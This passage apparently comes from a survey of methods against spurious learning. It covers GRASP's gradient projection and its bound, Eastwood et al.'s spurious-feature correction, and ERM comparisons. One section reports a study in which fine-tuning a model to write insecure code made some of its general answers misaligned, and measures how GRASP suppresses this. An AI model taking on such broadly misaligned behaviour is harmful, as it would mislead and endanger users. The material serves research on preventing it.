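2. For each matrix of changes, find the strongest direction, given by an output vector $u$ and an input vector $v$.
3. Discard the changes and fine-tune again from the start, removing that direction from every gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$$

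The original model keeps whatever it already knew along this direction, but the second fine-tuning cannot readily add to it.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove a bound on how well step 2 finds the right direction. Let $\alpha$ be the average strength of the unwanted push, $\lVert\mu_T\rVert$ the strength of the task's average push, and $r_T$ the number of directions over which the task spreads about evenly. With $N$ examples, the match between the direction found and the unwanted one, where 1 is perfect, is at least

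$$1 - \frac{2\lVert\mu_T\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{r_T}} - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

If the unwanted push is five times as strong as the task's push, and the task spreads over 25 directions, the first two terms give 0.92. If the pushes are equally strong and the task spreads over four directions, those terms give 0, so the theorem guarantees nothing. More data cannot help, because only the last term shrinks as $N$ grows.

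Gilligan-Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is "vacuous" when their assumptions fail. They call this "a feature, not a bug", because they say the method then correctly identifies nothing. But the algorithm loses only its guarantee, and still finds the strongest direction and blocks it. If the intended lesson were a single uniform habit, such as always answering in French, that direction could well be the lesson. They also suggest inspecting the direction and judging whether to remove it, which again requires a person who knows what the model should learn.

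In the main test, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write insecure code. After ordinary fine-tuning, it wrote insecure code in 93.9% of test cases, as intended, but 4.0% of its coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. With GRASP, it wrote insecure code in 92.3% of cases, and 0.0% of its answers were misaligned. With two versions of concept ablation, the models wrote insecure code in 84.8% and 87.3% of cases, and 0.5% and 2.4% of their answers were misaligned. When the researchers found the direction from labelled answers instead, misalignment was 0.6% after one pass through the data but 3.3% after two, apparently because the model had learned other directions for the same character.

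A less artificial test used financial advice from Reddit, selected so that 70% of it leaned politically to the right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics by 13.7 percentage points, and GRASP cut this increase to 6.1 points. Fine-tuning on this dataset also lowered the quality of the model's financial advice, from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77 without GRASP and 0.99 with it. The researchers chose all their datasets so that the assumptions plausibly held, so the results provide little evidence about cases where they do not.

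### Adjusting spurious features instead of discarding them

Most of these methods try to stop a model from using spurious features. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) argues that such features can be worth keeping if the model can learn how they relate to the label in each new setting. On the coloured digits, a model that uses only shape can score at most 75%. In the test environment, colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, so a model that had learned this could score 90% by predicting the opposite of what colour indicates.

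Their method learns the new relation without new labels, by using the stable feature's predictions in their place. Suppose shape is right 75% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to colour once the label is known. In the test environment, colour then agrees with the shape-based prediction in $0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 30\%$ of cases. Since shape's error rate is known, a correction recovers how often colour agrees with the true label:

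$$\frac{0.30 + 0.75 - 1}{0.75 + 0.75 - 1} = 0.10$$

The model then combines shape with the corrected use of colour. It scored 88.1% on the coloured digits, up from 70.6% before the adjustment. The gains were smaller on ordinary image collections. For example, accuracy on sketches rose from 69.7% to 71.8% when the model was trained on other kinds of pictures.

The method needs a stable predictor that gives accurate probabilities, which Eastwood and colleagues find by comparing several training environments. With only one environment, someone has to know which feature is stable, and a wrong choice causes serious errors. Suppose shape is the stable feature, but the method treats colour as stable and 85% accurate. In the test environment, colour and shape still agree 30% of the time. The correction now gives $(0.30 + 0.85 - 1)/(0.85 + 0.85 - 1) \approx 0.21$, so the method estimates that shape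 is right about 21% of the time, when it is right 75% of the time.

### How much better than standard training?

Methods that compare environments don't reliably beat ERM, even when they have the environment labels they need. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested many of these methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), choosing the settings for each with equal care. Creager and colleagues recount that neither IRM nor the other invariant methods consistently outperformed ERM across the image classification tasks.

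Some later comparisons found similar results. Eastwood and colleagues tested models on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and IRM's accuracy ranged from 0.6 percentage points below ERM's to 1.1 points above it. When properly tuned, all the methods they compared performed about equally well on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Lee and colleagues had reported that DivDis did better on Camelyon17 than other methods that use unlabelled images, so the result may depend on which methods researchers compare and how they tune them.

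On Waterbirds, by contrast, ERM does badly and the spurious feature is known. Yadav and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 70.8% for ERM and between 91.6% and 92.5% for three different methods that used group labels. Better tuning of ERM is unlikely to close that gap. But with the same type of network, Le and colleagues report 63% for ERM, and Kirichenko and colleagues report 73.8% on their own version of the dataset. Because results for the same method vary this much between papers, differences of a point or two between specialised methods mean little.

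One likely reason for the contrast is that group labels on Waterbirds identify the exact feature that causes the failures, while the name of a hospital or a style of picture identifies a mixture of differences, many of which may be unrelated to the model's errors. ERM also loses less accuracy when a spurious correlation only weakens in the new setting than when it reverses, as it does on the coloured digits.

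Tuning also uses outside information. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, the group-robustness methods they reviewed all use a validation set with many minority examples for tuning, even the methods that do not need group labels for training. Someone with data from a single environment, in which the spurious feature always matches the label, has no such set, and ordinary held-out data cannot replace it.
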